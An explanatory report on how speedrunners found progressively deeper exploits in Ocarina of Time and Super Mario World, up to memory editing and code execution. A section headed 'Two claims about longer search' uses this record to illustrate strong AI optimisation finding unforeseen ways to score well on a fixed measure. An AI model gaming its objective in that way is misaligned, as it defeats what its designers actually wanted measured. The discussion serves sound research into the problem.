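# How speedrunners found ever deeper exploits in video games, and what their record says about strong optimisation

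## What is a speedrun, and what makes one exploit deeper than another?

A speedrun is an attempt to complete a video game, or a set part of one, as fast as possible. The practice took shape in the 1990s, when games began to record players' times and to offer times to beat. *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game, had target times for each level and could save a player's performance as a small file of button presses, which other players could load and watch in their own copy of the game. The main leaderboard site, speedrun.com, now holds over 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users, according to *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025), an overview of speedrunning for AI researchers.

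A timed run needs a start and a finish that everyone accepts. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that starts the clock at the first button press the game requires and stops it at the last. Cook and colleagues describe the usual finish as the moment when the credits roll, or when the player loses control of the game for the last time. Neither definition mentions the levels in between. To claim a time, a runner uploads video of the attempt for a site's moderators to check against the rules. The moderators time it again where there is doubt, and look for signs that someone has joined several recordings into one. The site also bans tampering with the hardware.

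Times are only comparable under the same rules, so communities divide a game's runs into categories, each with its own rules and leaderboard. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes the common ones. An any% run may reach the end by any means the leaderboard site permits, whatever percentage of the game it completes. A 100% run must complete everything the community has agreed to count. A glitchless run may not use glitches, which are behaviours that the game's makers did not intend and that a player can trigger. An exploit is a glitch used deliberately. Since nobody can be certain what the makers intended, communities agree on what counts as a glitch, and some publish lists of allowed and banned techniques. Categories can also be specific to one game. *Super Mario 64*, in which the player collects stars to open new areas, has separate leaderboards for runs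 with 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars.

A tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, is a list of button presses and their timings. Its author builds it input by input, rather than playing in real time, in an emulator, a program that imitates a console and lets the author pause, save, rewind and inspect the game. TASVideos, a site that publishes such runs, compares the file to the roll of a player piano. These runs show what a game permits in principle and do not compete with human ones. Cook and colleagues point out that a human can match a TAS but never exceed it, because anyone could copy the faster human's inputs into a new file. Strictly, this is true only of the best possible TAS, which may not have been made yet. Players of *Super Mario Bros.* once thought many of its tricks feasible only with tools, but have since learned to perform some of them by hand.

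### Inside an old console game

The most famous exploits come from consoles of the 1980s and 1990s, which are simple enough to describe in a few paragraphs. One is the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), for which Nintendo released *Super Mario Bros.* in 1985. The cartridge holds the program in read-only memory, so nothing the player does can alter it. According to NESdev Wiki, a reference for people who program the console, a cartridge has 16 kibibytes or more of this program memory, while the console has 2 kibibytes of working memory for its processor. A kibibyte is 1,024 bytes, and a byte is a number from 0 to 255. *Super Mario Bros.* has to fit nearly everything that changes during play into those 2,048 numbers, including Mario's position and speed, the nearby enemies, the remaining lives and the current level.

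The program then repeats one routine for as long as the game runs. NESdev Wiki's *NMI thread* lists the steps in *Super Mario Bros.* in order: output the picture, output the sound, read the controller, and work out the consequences. A frame is one pass through this routine and lasts about a sixtieth of a second. Almost all console games read the controller once per frame, according to the TASVideos glossary. Niftski's *Super Mario Bros.* record of September 2023, at 4 minutes 54 seconds, therefore lasted roughly 17,600 frames, and the only input the console received from him was which buttons he was pressing on each frame.

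If an old console starts in the same state and receives the same inputs on the same frames, it ends up in the same state every time, barring electrical faults. Even events that look random come from a formula. So a trick that works once will work again for anyone who can reproduce the conditions. The publisher also cannot fix a cartridge it sold decades ago, so players can keep searching the same program for as long as they like.

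Some of the numbers in memory are pointers, which give the location of something else, such as the start of a level's layout or the next instruction for the processor to carry out. If a pointer holds the wrong number, the program goes to the wrong place and uses whatever it finds there. These machines don't label bytes by what they represent, so there are no labels to prevent this. The same 37 can be a position on the screen or the identity of an item, and the processor will execute it if it fetches it as an instruction.

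Players act on the game only through the controller, and their button presses change the contents of its working memory. Exploits differ in which of those contents the player can set, and how freely.

### Four levels of exploit

Speedrunners have no agreed scale for ranking exploits by depth, so this report uses its own. It has four levels, based on what the exploit lets the player control: movement, progress through the game, stored data, or the running program.

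The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* is a movement exploit. In each frame, the program moves Mario by his current speed, then checks whether he is inside something solid and, if so, pushes him back out. His foot can therefore be inside a wall for an instant. Each brick in the wall counts as a separate surface with a top to stand on, so if the player presses the jump button in exactly that frame, the program treats Mario as standing on the ground and starts a jump. Forward and colleagues attribute the glitch to two steps running in the wrong order, though this is an expert guess based on what happens on screen, not on the source code. The player gains a jump that the designers did not plan, but still has to cross the rest of the level.

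*Super Mario 64* has an exploit of progress. The game keeps certain doors locked until the player has earned entry. It also contains a rabbit called MIPS, which Mario can pick up. Mario takes up more room while holding the rabbit, so when he puts it down the program shifts him back a few pixels to compensate, without checking what is behind him. A player who stands with Mario's back to a locked door and drops the rabbit can pass through the door. The programming mistake is as small as the one behind the wall jump, but this exploit is a level deeper because it lets the player decide which of the game's requirements to meet.

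At the third level, which players call memory manipulation, the player changes stored data that the design gave no way to change. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, each kind of item has an identifying number. A technique called Reverse Bottle Adventure uses very specific actions to add or remove inventory items, and which items change depends on the identifying number or quantity of other items already there. The player can therefore calculate how to get an item without finishing the long quest that should lead to it. As Groß and colleagues observe, such techniques often require extensive knowledge of the game's logic or code, whereas jumping off a wall does not.

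The deepest exploits give the player control of the program. The full form is arbitrary code execution (ACE), in which the console runs instructions that the player has supplied. The standard example is *Super Mario World*, where the runner SethBling reached the credits in 45 seconds without completing a level. In the first level, he jumped and threw shells until the objects on the screen stood at exact pixel positions. The game stores these positions as numbers in memory, and the numbers formed a pointer to the start of the credits routine. He then used a flaw in how the game loads such objects to make the processor jump there.

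It is debatable whether that is ACE in the strict sense, because the credits were already on the cartridge. Makers of tool-assisted runs argued over the boundary in *At what point is executing arbitrary code actually arbitrary*, a forum thread started by a programmer called Nach. One participant held that a jump to the ending does not qualify when the game already contains the code. Another, Tub, proposed testing whether the exploit could replace the game with *Tetris*, or any other game for the same machine. Related bugs in *Super Mario World* pass this test. A team at a live event used them to turn the running game into a version of *Super Mario Maker*, which Nintendo published 25 years after the original. A third participant, Patashu, raised a case at the lower boundary. In the early *Pokémon* games, a player can stretch the inventory beyond its proper length and use it to change where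 the exit of a building leads. Patashu considered this memory editing, which becomes ACE only if the console later runs the altered values as code. By these standards, the 45-second run is among the shallower exploits at the fourth level. It belongs there because the player controls what the processor does next, even though the code it jumps to is Nintendo's.

Scholars have already classified speedrunning techniques in other ways. Groß and colleagues summarise two schemes. Newman separates techniques into those that make the best use of intended mechanics (in *Ocarina of Time*, walking backwards is faster than walking forwards), those that exploit programming errors, and those that rebuild the connections between parts of a game. Scully-Blaker sorts whole runs into "finesse" runs, which largely respect the boundaries of the story, and "deconstructive" runs, which break its sequence. Forward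 and colleagues classified 237 glitches in four Mario games by the programming mistake behind each. Their scheme is the most exact of the three, but the type of mistake is a poor guide to what the player gains from it. The rabbit glitch, which opens a locked part of the game, arises because the program checks a condition and acts on it later, when it may no longer hold. The same type of mistake lets a player of the same game win a footrace in zero seconds, by flying from cannon to cannon and landing only at the finishing post. A ranking by control separates such cases, though some placements near the boundaries are arguable.

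Depth in this sense is separate from time saved, although the two tend to go together. According to the TASVideos glossary, game-breaking glitches, which often involve corrupted memory or save data, usually shorten a run dramatically. But a deep exploit needs preparation, such as putting the shells in place or collecting the right items in the right quantities, and in a short game this could take more time than the exploit saves. Other deep exploits have nothing to do with speed. The *Super Mario Maker* demonstration was a show for an audience, and participants in Nach's thread mention players making a 1998 game play music from a 2011 cartoon.

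### What the clock measures

When the developers of *Doom* set a target time for each level, they could assume that anyone who beat it was good at the game, because that player knew the map and wasted few shots. Time was a proxy for skilful play, meaning a measure that people optimise in place of what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it. At first, speed and skill improve together, and a runner who takes corners more tightly is both faster and better at the game. Speed stops tracking skill when a faster time no longer requires playing most of the game. SethBling's 45-second run is faster than every run that visits the castles and fights the final boss, but it is poor evidence of how well he would do at either.

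Many any% runners would say that speed by any permitted means is their goal, not a stand-in for some other goal. They know what the category allows, so they could fairly object that nobody has been fooled. Placing shells to the pixel also takes great skill, though not a kind any designer had in mind. The objection holds for many runners, but less well for whole communities. Some communities keep glitchless leaderboards, and they would have little reason to do so if a low time were all that anyone valued.

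### Two claims about longer search

Some people who think about advanced AI use speedruns to illustrate strong optimisation. Like a community of runners, a system trained to maximise a score searches for whatever does well by a fixed measure, whether or not the designer thought of it. Those who make this comparison infer from the speedrunning record that longer and harder search finds new kinds of exploit, not only more of the old kind. Someone who had seen only a game's early runs, with their cleaner jumps and shorter routes, would have had little reason to expect players to one day edit its memory, let alone reprogram it. If this pattern is general, a weak optimiser's behaviour is a poor guide to how a strong one will behave.

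The rival claim is that longer search finds ever smaller time savings of the same kind. Its best support comes from Erdil and Sevilla's *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), which covers 1,731 world records from 25 categories. They found that the typical saving falls in proportion to a fixed power of the number of records already set, a pattern called a power law. A few categories show a trend break, a sudden change from slow to fast improvement, and none appears to show two. Erdil and Sevilla fitted a similar model to machine-learning systems' scores on standard tests and concluded that sudden large improvements on those tests are unlikely, though they could not rule them out.

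The first claim is about the kind of exploit and the second is about how much time it saves, so both could be true of the same game. Players might gain control of the program and save only two seconds, and the times alone would not show that anything unusual had happened. But the claims lead to different expectations about a leaderboard that has hardly changed for years. Under the second claim, there is probably little left to find, while under the first, it may only be that nobody has found the next kind of exploit yet. To tell which is right, we need to know what players discovered and in what order, as well as how far the times fell.

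## How did Ocarina of Time fall from five hours to a few minutes?

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* came out for the Nintendo 64 in 1998, and players have since found exploits in it at all four levels. Its hero, Link, starts as a child in Kokiri Forest, where the first dungeon lies inside the Great Deku Tree. Three childhood dungeons give him the Spiritual Stones, which open the Door of Time. Behind the door he takes the Master Sword and becomes an adult. He then collects medallions from five temples, enters Ganon's Castle, beats the villain Ganondorf, escapes a collapsing tower and fights Ganondorf again as the monster Ganon. Nintendo meant all this to take 25 to 35 hours, according to *Using Glitches for… Speedrunning?* (Reid, 2026).

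The any% record is now 3 minutes 47 seconds, by a runner called CountLG. Scott (2024), in *Ocarina of Time Speedrun Gets a Route Refresh*, gave it as 3:47.900 on 8 August 2024. The leaderboard in ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time* lists a 3:47 by the same player, dated 10/11/2024. Whether that means October or November, it is later than August, so he has probably taken off another fraction of a second.

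Reid's earliest times are 6 hours 45 minutes in 2003 and 5 hours 4 minutes in 2005. Ray's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in ‘Ocarina of Time’* follows the record from there to September 2018. Reid describes 2013 to 2020 as a plateau at around 18 minutes. This slightly overstates how flat the record was, though it fell by only 72 seconds in about five years. Game Informer's *New Zelda* (2015) reported a time of 18:06.96 in January 2015, down from 18:10 the previous August. The record had fallen to 17:47 by May 2015 (Nintendo Life, *The Ocarina of Time Speedrun World Record Has Been Beaten Yet Again*, 2015) and to 16:58 four years later (Nintendo Life, *Speedrunner Finishes Zelda Ocarina of Time in Under 17 Minutes*, 2019).

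The record then fell by seven minutes in two months. In January 2020 Kotaku covered the first two records set with the new technique, 13:48 and 12:59, and in February its *Ocarina Of Time Speedruns Are Now Under Ten Minutes* (2020) reported 9:56. Reid dates the technique's discovery to January 2020, when it first produced a record, but the notes to a run on TASVideos and a January 2020 TechSpot article both put it in October 2019. game2gether's *Ocarina of Time Speedrun in unter 8 Minuten* later reported a 7:48, and Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of Zelda* has dated times from 2022 and 2023.

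| Date | Any% record | What made it possible | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6 h 45 min | Fast play, with glitches discouraged | Reid |
| 2005 | 5 h 4 min | A glitch involving temporary invincibility | Reid |
| From 2006 | Under 3 h 30 min | Skipping three adult bosses ("Five Bosses") | Ray |
| Late 2008 | About 1 h 20 min | Reverse Bottle Adventure | Ray |
| Early 2012 | 54:02 | The same, plus a way through the Door of Time | Ray |
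| February–April 2012 | 46:52 | Wrong warp from the Fire Temple to the credits | Ray |
| April 2012 | 34:59 | Wrong warp from the first dungeon to the last fight (Ganondoor) | Ray |
| August 2014 | 18:10 | Ganondoor, with faster movement and smaller skips | Game Informer |
| May 2015 | 17:47 | Ganondoor, with a quicker way to get a bottle | Nintendo Life |
| July 2019 | 16:58 | The same route, refined | Nintendo Life |
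| January 2020 | 12:59 | Stale reference manipulation, used to reach the credits | Kotaku |
| February 2020 | 9:56 | The same glitch with a different warp | Kotaku |
| Early 2020 | 7:48 | The same glitch, refined | game2gether |
| 2022 | 3:55.466 | The same glitch, with a file name that alters memory | Guinness World Records |
| May 2023 | 3:50.950 | The same route, refined | Guinness World Records |
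| By August 2024 | 3:47.900 | The same route, refined | Scott |

### Getting under an hour

Part of the early fall came from a change of rules rather than new discoveries. Ray notes that players had written about one important bottle glitch as early as 1999, but Twin Galaxies, which kept the world records at the time, banned it along with others. Until about 2005, a record run was mostly the normal game played fast. The early times may also be unreliable, because TSA, the leading runner of those years, turned out to have joined separately recorded pieces into single runs.

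From 2006, Japanese players led with the Five Bosses route. The game lets Link into Ganon's Castle once he has the Shadow and Spirit medallions and doesn't check for the other three. Presumably the designers thought nobody could beat those two temples without the equipment from the rest. Players used jump tricks to get Link into areas meant for later in the game, which let them skip three temple bosses. This exploit of progress had brought the record below three hours by the end of 2008.

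On 26 April 2007 a player called Acryte worked out how to get the two medallions without entering any temple. The technique, Reverse Bottle Adventure, starts with a bottle on the B button, where the sword normally goes. Whenever Link uses a bottle, the game records its new contents, and it finds where to write them by counting from the button the player pressed. Counting from B leads it to another button, and it uses the item on that button to work out where in the inventory to write. If that item is a Broken Goron's Sword, the game writes to the medallion data and marks the medallions as collected. Getting the sword took a long chain of errands, but by late 2008 runs with this route took about half as long as before.

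A player called Mitijitsu then found that a few side hops and a jump attack could push Link through the closed Door of Time. Players no longer needed the stones, so they could skip the childhood dungeons. Zaccio's 54:02 in early 2012 used both finds. Players were editing the game's memory before they could get through one of its doors, so they did not find its exploits in order of depth.

### How the wrong warp works

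On 19 February 2012 a player called ChristianF23 posted a way to skip the cutscenes at the end of a temple. After a boss dies, a column of blue light appears, which carries Link out of the temple. The player normally loses control when Link steps into the light. With the trick, the player keeps control and can send Link through a door, or let him die, before the light takes him. When players tried this in the Fire Temple, Link arrived at the entrance to the Forest Temple.

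Runners cut the time by exploiting how the game chooses where Link goes next. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp Explained* describes a table of 1,556 entrances, in which each record specifies a scene to load and a place to put Link. The game uses two stored values to choose a record: a base number, which is where the records for a particular entrance begin, and a cutscene number.

The first four records for an entrance cover Link as a child by day, a child by night, an adult by day and an adult by night. For an ordinary exit, the game therefore takes the base number and adds 2 if Link is an adult and 1 if it is night. If a cutscene should play on arrival, the game instead adds 4 to the base number, to skip those records, and then adds the cutscene number. The title sequence, for example, has base number 205 and cutscene number 3, so the game loads record 212.

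The program should set both values for the same destination, but the glitch leaves them set for different ones. In the Deku Tree, stepping into the blue light sets a base number for the forest outside and a cutscene number of 1. If the player opens the door of the boss's room on the right frame while the light is still taking effect, the base number changes to 594, which leads back into the dungeon, but the cutscene number stays at 1. The game then computes 594 + 4 + 1 = 599, the record for the collapsing tower at the end of the game.

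To keep control in the light, the player uses a glitch called Ocarina Items. According to TASVideos, Link empties a bottle of bugs or fish and catches them again. While he is holding up the full bottle, the player makes him jump and, in mid-air, presses the bottle's button and then another item's. Link then plays that item, often his sword, as if it were an ocarina. The wrong warp therefore needed a bottle and something to put in it, and much of the route was spent collecting them.

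The arrival can still go wrong. The tower scene has no cutscene for this entrance, so the game tries to play whatever its cutscene pointer still points to. The result may be nothing, a cutscene that never ends, or a crash. Some of the dungeon's temporary data also carries over after the jump. If Link has knocked down a certain ladder in the Deku Tree, one of the gates outside the tower is already open, because the game stores both facts in the same place.

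This is an exploit of progress when classified by what the player controls, because the program itself wrote both numbers and only their combination is new. It is close to memory manipulation, though, since players choose destinations by doing arithmetic on stored values.

At first, runners used the glitch to go from the Fire Temple straight to the credits, and ZFG finished in 46:52 this way. Then r0bd0g and sockfolder discovered Ganondoor, according to Zelda Dungeon's *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes*. Ganondoor skips less of the ending, because the player still has to fight Ganon, but it starts in the first dungeon, so Link never has to become an adult. ZFG used it to finish in 34:59, almost 12 minutes faster than his credits run. The fight requires the Master Sword, which Link has not collected by then, but a cutscene still shows Ganon knocking it out of his hand, and the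 player can then pick it up from the ground.

### Seven years on one route

Runners were under 25 minutes by mid-April 2012, and they then got down to 18:10 without finding another way to skip most of the game. Bloobiebla found how to slip past Mido, a character who blocks the path to the Deku Tree until Link has a sword and shield. In the tower, rolling into a falling rock could fling Link through a door and most of the way down to Ganon. Players estimated that this worked about 8% of the time, until Skater82297 found that targeting Princess Zelda on exact frames gave Link the right angle every time. Narcissa Wright, who set the 18:10, also switched to a Chinese version of the console because it displayed text faster.

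The next glitch to change the route was Get Item Manipulation, which ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Defeat Ganon (Classic Kak) (Beginner)* dates to 5 February 2015. If Link collects an item when the game can't hand it over yet, the game stores the item's number until it can. Running next to a treasure chest replaces the stored number with the negative of the number of the item inside. A chest in the Deku Tree contains a map, number 65, and the game treats −65 as a bottle. If the player walks up to the chest without opening it and then triggers the delayed handover, Link receives a bottle, even though the dungeon doesn't contain one.

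This is memory manipulation, a level deeper than the wrong warp, but according to TASVideos it saved only a little more than a minute in a tool-assisted run. It only provided the bottle that the existing route already needed. The much shallower movement tricks of 2012 to 2014 together saved far more time.

### A rock that is no longer there

The next discovery came in October 2019, when a player known as Glitches0and0stuff changed rooms while Link's boomerang was carrying an object back to him, and the object turned into a door. Players had seen something similar with an explosive in 2007, but by 2019 they had much better tools for examining the game's memory. Within two weeks, the same player used the glitch to change the contents of a treasure chest. Two weeks later players achieved code execution, and about a month after that they had what they call total control.

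The game keeps its rocks, doors, enemies and other objects, which programmers call actors, in a region of working memory called the heap. It loads and unloads them as Link moves around, so the same stretch of memory can hold a rock and later part of a door. The heap also contains the code for each type of actor, so a misplaced write can change the game's own instructions, unlike in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the program sits in read-only memory.

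When Link picks up a rock, the program stores a pointer to it. While he carries it, the program uses the pointer to write the position of his hands and the direction he is facing into the rock's data, so that the rock moves with him. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview* lists where in the rock's data each value goes, with the three coordinates starting 36 bytes in.

Reid explains that picking up the rock normally also sets a flag that stops it from unloading, so Link can carry it into another area. But the program doesn't update actors that are too far from the camera. A camera glitch lets the player leave the camera behind, so that the rock goes out of range just as Link picks it up and the program doesn't set the flag. When Link walks into the next area, the rock unloads, but the pointer to it remains. Another actor, or the code for one, loads into the space the rock occupied. The program keeps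 following the old pointer and writes Link's position and direction into that space, as if it still held the rock.

Programmers call this fault use after free. A program frees a piece of memory, making the space available for something else, but keeps using its old pointer to that space. Players called their version stale reference manipulation, because "reference" is another word for such a pointer.

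The result is usually a crash. To get something useful, players have to arrange the heap so that the right piece of data or code loads exactly where the writes will land. In the TASVideos run, Link collects certain rupees (the game's money) and then crosses back and forth between the village and the clearing in front of the Deku Tree. On some crossings he is charging a sword attack, which the game loads as a separate actor. On others the camera has to face towards or away from Mido, which determines whether he is in memory.

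ZeldaSpeedRuns divides the uses of the glitch into three types. Players can change an actor's data, such as the contents of a chest, which is memory manipulation. They can change a pointer to code so that the game runs a different one of its own routines, which gives them the limited control over the processor that SethBling had in *Super Mario World*. Or they can change the code itself or add their own, which is arbitrary code execution in the strict sense.

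### From an angle to an instruction

The TASVideos run gets from controlling one number, the direction Link is facing, to running code in a few steps. The direction has 65,536 possible values. Carrying the unloaded rock, Link returns to the village and drops it while facing one of 44 directions in a narrow range. The value of his direction overwrites part of an instruction in the code for an invisible actor that normally rewards him for jumping across some platforms in time. The instruction is a branch, which tells the processor to continue from another place, and it now leads into the data about Link.

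The directions in which Link last moved and last aimed are also stored there, side by side, as two-byte angles. An instruction for this processor takes up four bytes, so the processor can read the two angles together as one instruction. The player has to set them to 0804 and 75E4 in base 16, because 080475E4 is an instruction to jump to where the console stores the latest controller input. Any other value would crash the game. The invisible actor's code runs only when the actor comes into view, so the player sets the aiming angle first and has a few frames to correct the movement angle as the camera turns.

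A controller's input also takes up four bytes, two for the buttons and one for each axis of the stick, so the processor will try to execute any combination as an instruction. On the first frame, the input includes the Z and R buttons, with the stick at −16 on both axes. The buttons mean "put this number into temporary storage", and the stick position is the number. The next frame's buttons copy the number into the cutscene pointer. Meanwhile, another controller supplies an instruction to return to the normal program, which keeps the game from crashing. After six frames, the pointer leads to the credits and the game starts to play them.

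No human could do this reliably with two controllers. Runners instead used the name of the save file, which the player types before the game begins. The program keeps the characters in memory as bytes, which the processor can also execute as instructions. In the first record runs, according to TheGamer, the player picked up a few items, reset the game, and spent more than three minutes on precisely timed button presses before the credits appeared.

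### A shallower route to a faster time

Since July 2021 the fastest runs have used the file name in another way, which involves a hidden fairy that gives off light. The program keeps its lights in a list, where each entry contains the addresses of the entries before and after it. To remove a light, the program links the two neighbouring entries by writing each one's address into the other.

The player uses stale reference manipulation to make the fairy's pointer lead to the file name instead of to a light. When Link leaves the area, the fairy unloads and the program tries to remove its light. It treats the two halves of the name as the addresses of the light's neighbours, and writes each half to a location determined by the other. The right name therefore lets the player write to almost any part of memory. Scott gives one that works on the Wii U, a later Nintendo console. In base 16, it is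 two addresses, 8011AC81 and 800346C7. According to Reid, one write in the record route turns the grass in Kokiri Forest into an exit, and the other sets the cutscene number. Link then leaves the area and arrives in the credits.

This is another wrong warp, and it uses the same pairing of an entrance and a cutscene number that players exploited in 2012. It appears to be shallower than the exploit it replaced. The code that Reid prints is Nintendo's own routine for removing a light, supplied with false addresses, and nothing in it makes the console execute instructions from the player. Reid still describes the exploit as code execution, and ZeldaSpeedRuns puts the any% credits warp under that heading. If Reid's listing is the whole mechanism, the record now relies on memory manipulation, and runners gave up some control over the game because they could reach the credits faster without it.

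The route works on the Wii's downloadable version of the game but not on the original console. GamesRadar+'s *Zelda*, an article on the Wii U discovery, attributes this to a bug in the Wii's emulator. The fastest run now relies on a mistake Nintendo made in separate software after the game's release in 1998.

Runners also have little time left to save. game2gether noted that in the 7:48 run of 2020, the player could not move freely for almost three minutes. If the opening takes about as long in the current runs, a 3:47 includes less than a minute of actual play. In spring 2023 the record fell from 3:52.400 to 3:51.770 and then to 3:50.950. The Wii U name might save two more seconds, but the method uses a second controller with a rubber band around its stick, and the rules allow only one.

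### Triforce%

Players can also use their control of the program for things other than finishing the game. In January 2020 ZFG used the glitch to fill a village with Arwings, the spaceships from *Star Fox 64*. TechSpot explained that Nintendo had reused an Arwing's movements for a dragon in *Ocarina of Time* and left the whole spaceship on the cartridge, where players had previously reached it only with cheat devices.

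Triforce%, a demonstration at Summer Games Done Quick in 2022, went further. It was named after the sacred object that players had long hoped to find in the game. The runner Savestate set up the code execution exploit, and then TASBot, a device that sends prepared inputs to a console, transmitted new data through the controller ports. The game showed material based on pre-release articles, players' legends and *Breath of the Wild*, a 2017 Zelda game. At the end it displayed messages from viewers of the broadcast.

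Those messages are the best evidence of full control, since nobody could have stored them on a cartridge in 1998. The show lasted 53 minutes, about fourteen times as long as the any% record, and it did not compete with any speedrun. TASVideos later accepted it as an "Event" (PancakeTurtle, 2024, *Submission #9406*).

### Which finds were new?

Three discoveries introduced new kinds of exploit: the bottle on the B button, the mismatch between entrance and cutscene numbers, and the pointer to an unloaded object. Most of the others made one of these easier to use. Ganondoor applied a two-month-old glitch to a different dungeon, and Get Item Manipulation supplied the bottle it needed. The file-name route combined the wrong warp of 2012 with the memory fault of 2019. The new kinds of exploit also relied on older tricks. The wrong warp depended on a bottle glitch to keep control of Link, and the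 TASVideos run gets its unloaded rock with a known camera glitch, Walking While Talking.

Some of the players whose discoveries led to these exploits were not looking for a faster way to finish the game. ChristianF23 wanted to skip a few cutscenes, and Glitches0and0stuff had noticed a boomerang behaving strangely.

Older kinds of exploit could still have lowered the any% record during its long plateau before 2020. When stale reference manipulation took over any%, many runners kept the older style of run in a separate category that forbids it. In January 2024, one of them, Dannyb, accidentally found Ganonfloor, a warp that replaces Ganondoor. It starts in the second dungeon and saves about a minute, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 12 years, Zelda speedrunners just made Ocarina of Time's most popular*. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to defeat Ganon in The Legend of Zelda* lists a run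 in this category at under 10 minutes 42 seconds. The any% record before stale reference manipulation was 16:58, so runners have since saved more than six minutes without it. Older methods may therefore have been enough to save almost half of the roughly thirteen minutes that any% has lost since 2019. The comparison is imperfect because runners after 2019 knew far more about the game's memory, which may have helped them in this category too.

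Nintendo released a remake of the game for the Switch 2 on 5 November 2026, which gave players a new program to search for exploits. According to Menow's *Zelda Ocarina of Time remake*, the best runs soon took about three hours, roughly as long as the best runs of the original in 2008, ten years after its release. The runner Linkus7 explained that the remake, too, requires only the Shadow and Spirit medallions, so players already knew which temples to leave unfinished. Players are also still finding exploits in the original. In October 2026 GamesRadar+'s *After 28 years, new Zelda* reported that using a bottled item just as an attack ends can overwrite the attack's damage, which lets Link beat Ganondorf without the arrows he is supposed to need.

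## How can a player reprogram a game with a controller?

*Super Mario World*, which Nintendo released for the Super Nintendo (SNES) in 1990, runs almost entirely from its cartridge, so players can't overwrite most of its instructions as they can in *Ocarina of Time*. To run their own instructions, players have to write them into working memory and then get the processor to go there. They do this most often for the credits warp, which takes the game from one of its first levels to the ending.

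*All Five Games (SMAS+SMW) ACE* describes in detail how this works. It is a players' guide to finishing all five games on a cartridge that combined *Super Mario World* with four older Mario games. The guide includes a credits warp and gives the value of each byte the player has to set.

### Four shells

*Super Mario World* has slots for twelve moving objects, which programmers call sprites. They include enemies, turtle shells and Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides. Levels are too wide for one byte to hold a sprite's horizontal position, so the game splits it into two bytes. A table in working memory stores the lower byte for each slot. This byte starts again from 0 every 256 pixels.

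Yoshi can take a shell into his mouth and spit it out. A red shell comes out as fireballs, and the game stores the point where they appear as the shell's last position. The player can therefore write a byte by choosing where Yoshi stands when he spits. A new sprite takes the highest free slot, so the turtle that loaded last is in slot 0. The player has to pick up that turtle first and then work upwards through the slots.

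The guide gives each byte in base 16, as two digits from 0 to F. For the credits warp, it uses four shells:

| Shell | Position within a 256-pixel stretch | Byte in base 16 | How the processor reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 152 | 98 | Copy the number in register Y to register A |
| Second | 146 | 92 | Store the number in A at the address held in the following location |
| Third | 61 | 3D | The location is 3D |
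| Fourth | 96 | 60 | Return to the code that called this |

Y is a register, a place inside the processor for a number it is working on. Location 3D always holds the address 0100, so these instructions copy the number in Y to 0100, where the game keeps its mode, a byte that determines which part of the program runs. According to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015), mode 14 is a normal level and mode 1C is midway through the credits. The guide uses mode 20, which is also in the middle of the credits. If Y contains 20 when the processor reaches the shells, the game continues from that point in the credits.

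### Four controllers

The player sets Y with the controllers. An SNES controller has twelve buttons, and the console stores their state in two bytes every frame. With two multitaps (adapters for extra controllers), the console stores the state of four controllers in eight adjacent bytes. The player holds one controller and clamps down buttons on the other three.

| Controller, in memory order | Buttons held | Bytes | How the processor reads them |
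|---|---|---|---|
| First (the player's own) | A | 80 00 | Continue with the next instruction |
| Second | A, L, Select | A0 20 | Put 20 in register Y |
| Third | L, B, Y, Select, Down | 20 E4 | Run the code at an address whose lower byte is E4 |
| Fourth | Y, Select | 00 60 | The upper byte is 00; afterwards, return |

The table of positions starts at address 00E4, so the controller inputs load the number and then run the shells' positions as a subroutine.

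The first byte of each pair entered on a controller can have only 16 different values, because four of the pair's bits have no button and are always zero. Shells can provide any value, but they take longer to place. The guide also describes faster versions in which the player places fewer shells but swaps controllers or moves the clamps.

### Getting the processor to the controllers

When Mario collects a power-up, such as a mushroom, the game looks up the address of the right routine in a table. The entry it reads depends on Mario's current state, a number. A glitch called powerup incrementation raises this number beyond the values the designers defined. In the guide, the player does this twice to reach state 5, in which collecting an extra life makes the game read past the end of the table. The player's first program, which uses three shells, then changes the state to 21, in which collecting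 an ordinary mushroom has the same effect.

The program uses whatever lies beyond the table as an address. In this case, the address leads to the part of working memory that stores where to draw each picture on the screen. The processor starts executing Yoshi's screen position as instructions, which does no harm if he is in the right place.

The processor next reads the data left behind by a shell that has disappeared. The shell's horizontal position is 4C, which the processor treats as an instruction to jump. The following two bytes give the destination, lower byte first. They are F0, the height the game gives to pictures no longer in use, and 8C, the number of the shell's picture. The player chose only the 4C, but the resulting address, 8CF0, happens to fall in the middle of an instruction on the cartridge. When the processor starts reading there, the bytes form a different instruction,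 which sends it back into working memory.

It arrives at the data for a white splat, which the player made earlier by throwing a shell upwards. That data contains another jump, whose destination comes from two more bytes, the vertical speeds of two fragments of Yoshi's eggshell. The player has scrolled the screen so that one fragment went out of view early, at speed 18, while the other finished at 42. Together the two speeds form the address 4218, where the console stores controller input.

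In this route to the credits warp, the eggshell speeds form the address of the ending and the shells are instructions, though short descriptions often say that the shells spell out the address. This exploit is deeper than a jump to an existing routine because the player has supplied code, even if it is only four bytes long, and could have supplied different code.

### From tools to human hands

Makers of tool-assisted runs did this first. On 30 April 2013, TASVideos published a run that went from Yoshi's Island 2, one of the two levels available at the start, straight to the credits. It was 56 seconds faster than the previous tool-assisted run and needed eight controllers.

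Its author, Masterjun, later found a simpler trigger, which he explains in a submission to TASVideos. Mario and Yoshi's tongue have to reach a coin at the same moment. The coin disappears, but the program still records Yoshi as holding something in a particular slot. If an enemy called a Chargin' Chuck then takes that slot, it appears in Yoshi's mouth. Chucks carry the marker for power-ups, presumably by mistake, but this normally has no effect because a second marker prevents Yoshi's tongue from catching them. When Yoshi swallows one, the program looks for a power-up routine that doesn't exist and jumps to address 014A13.

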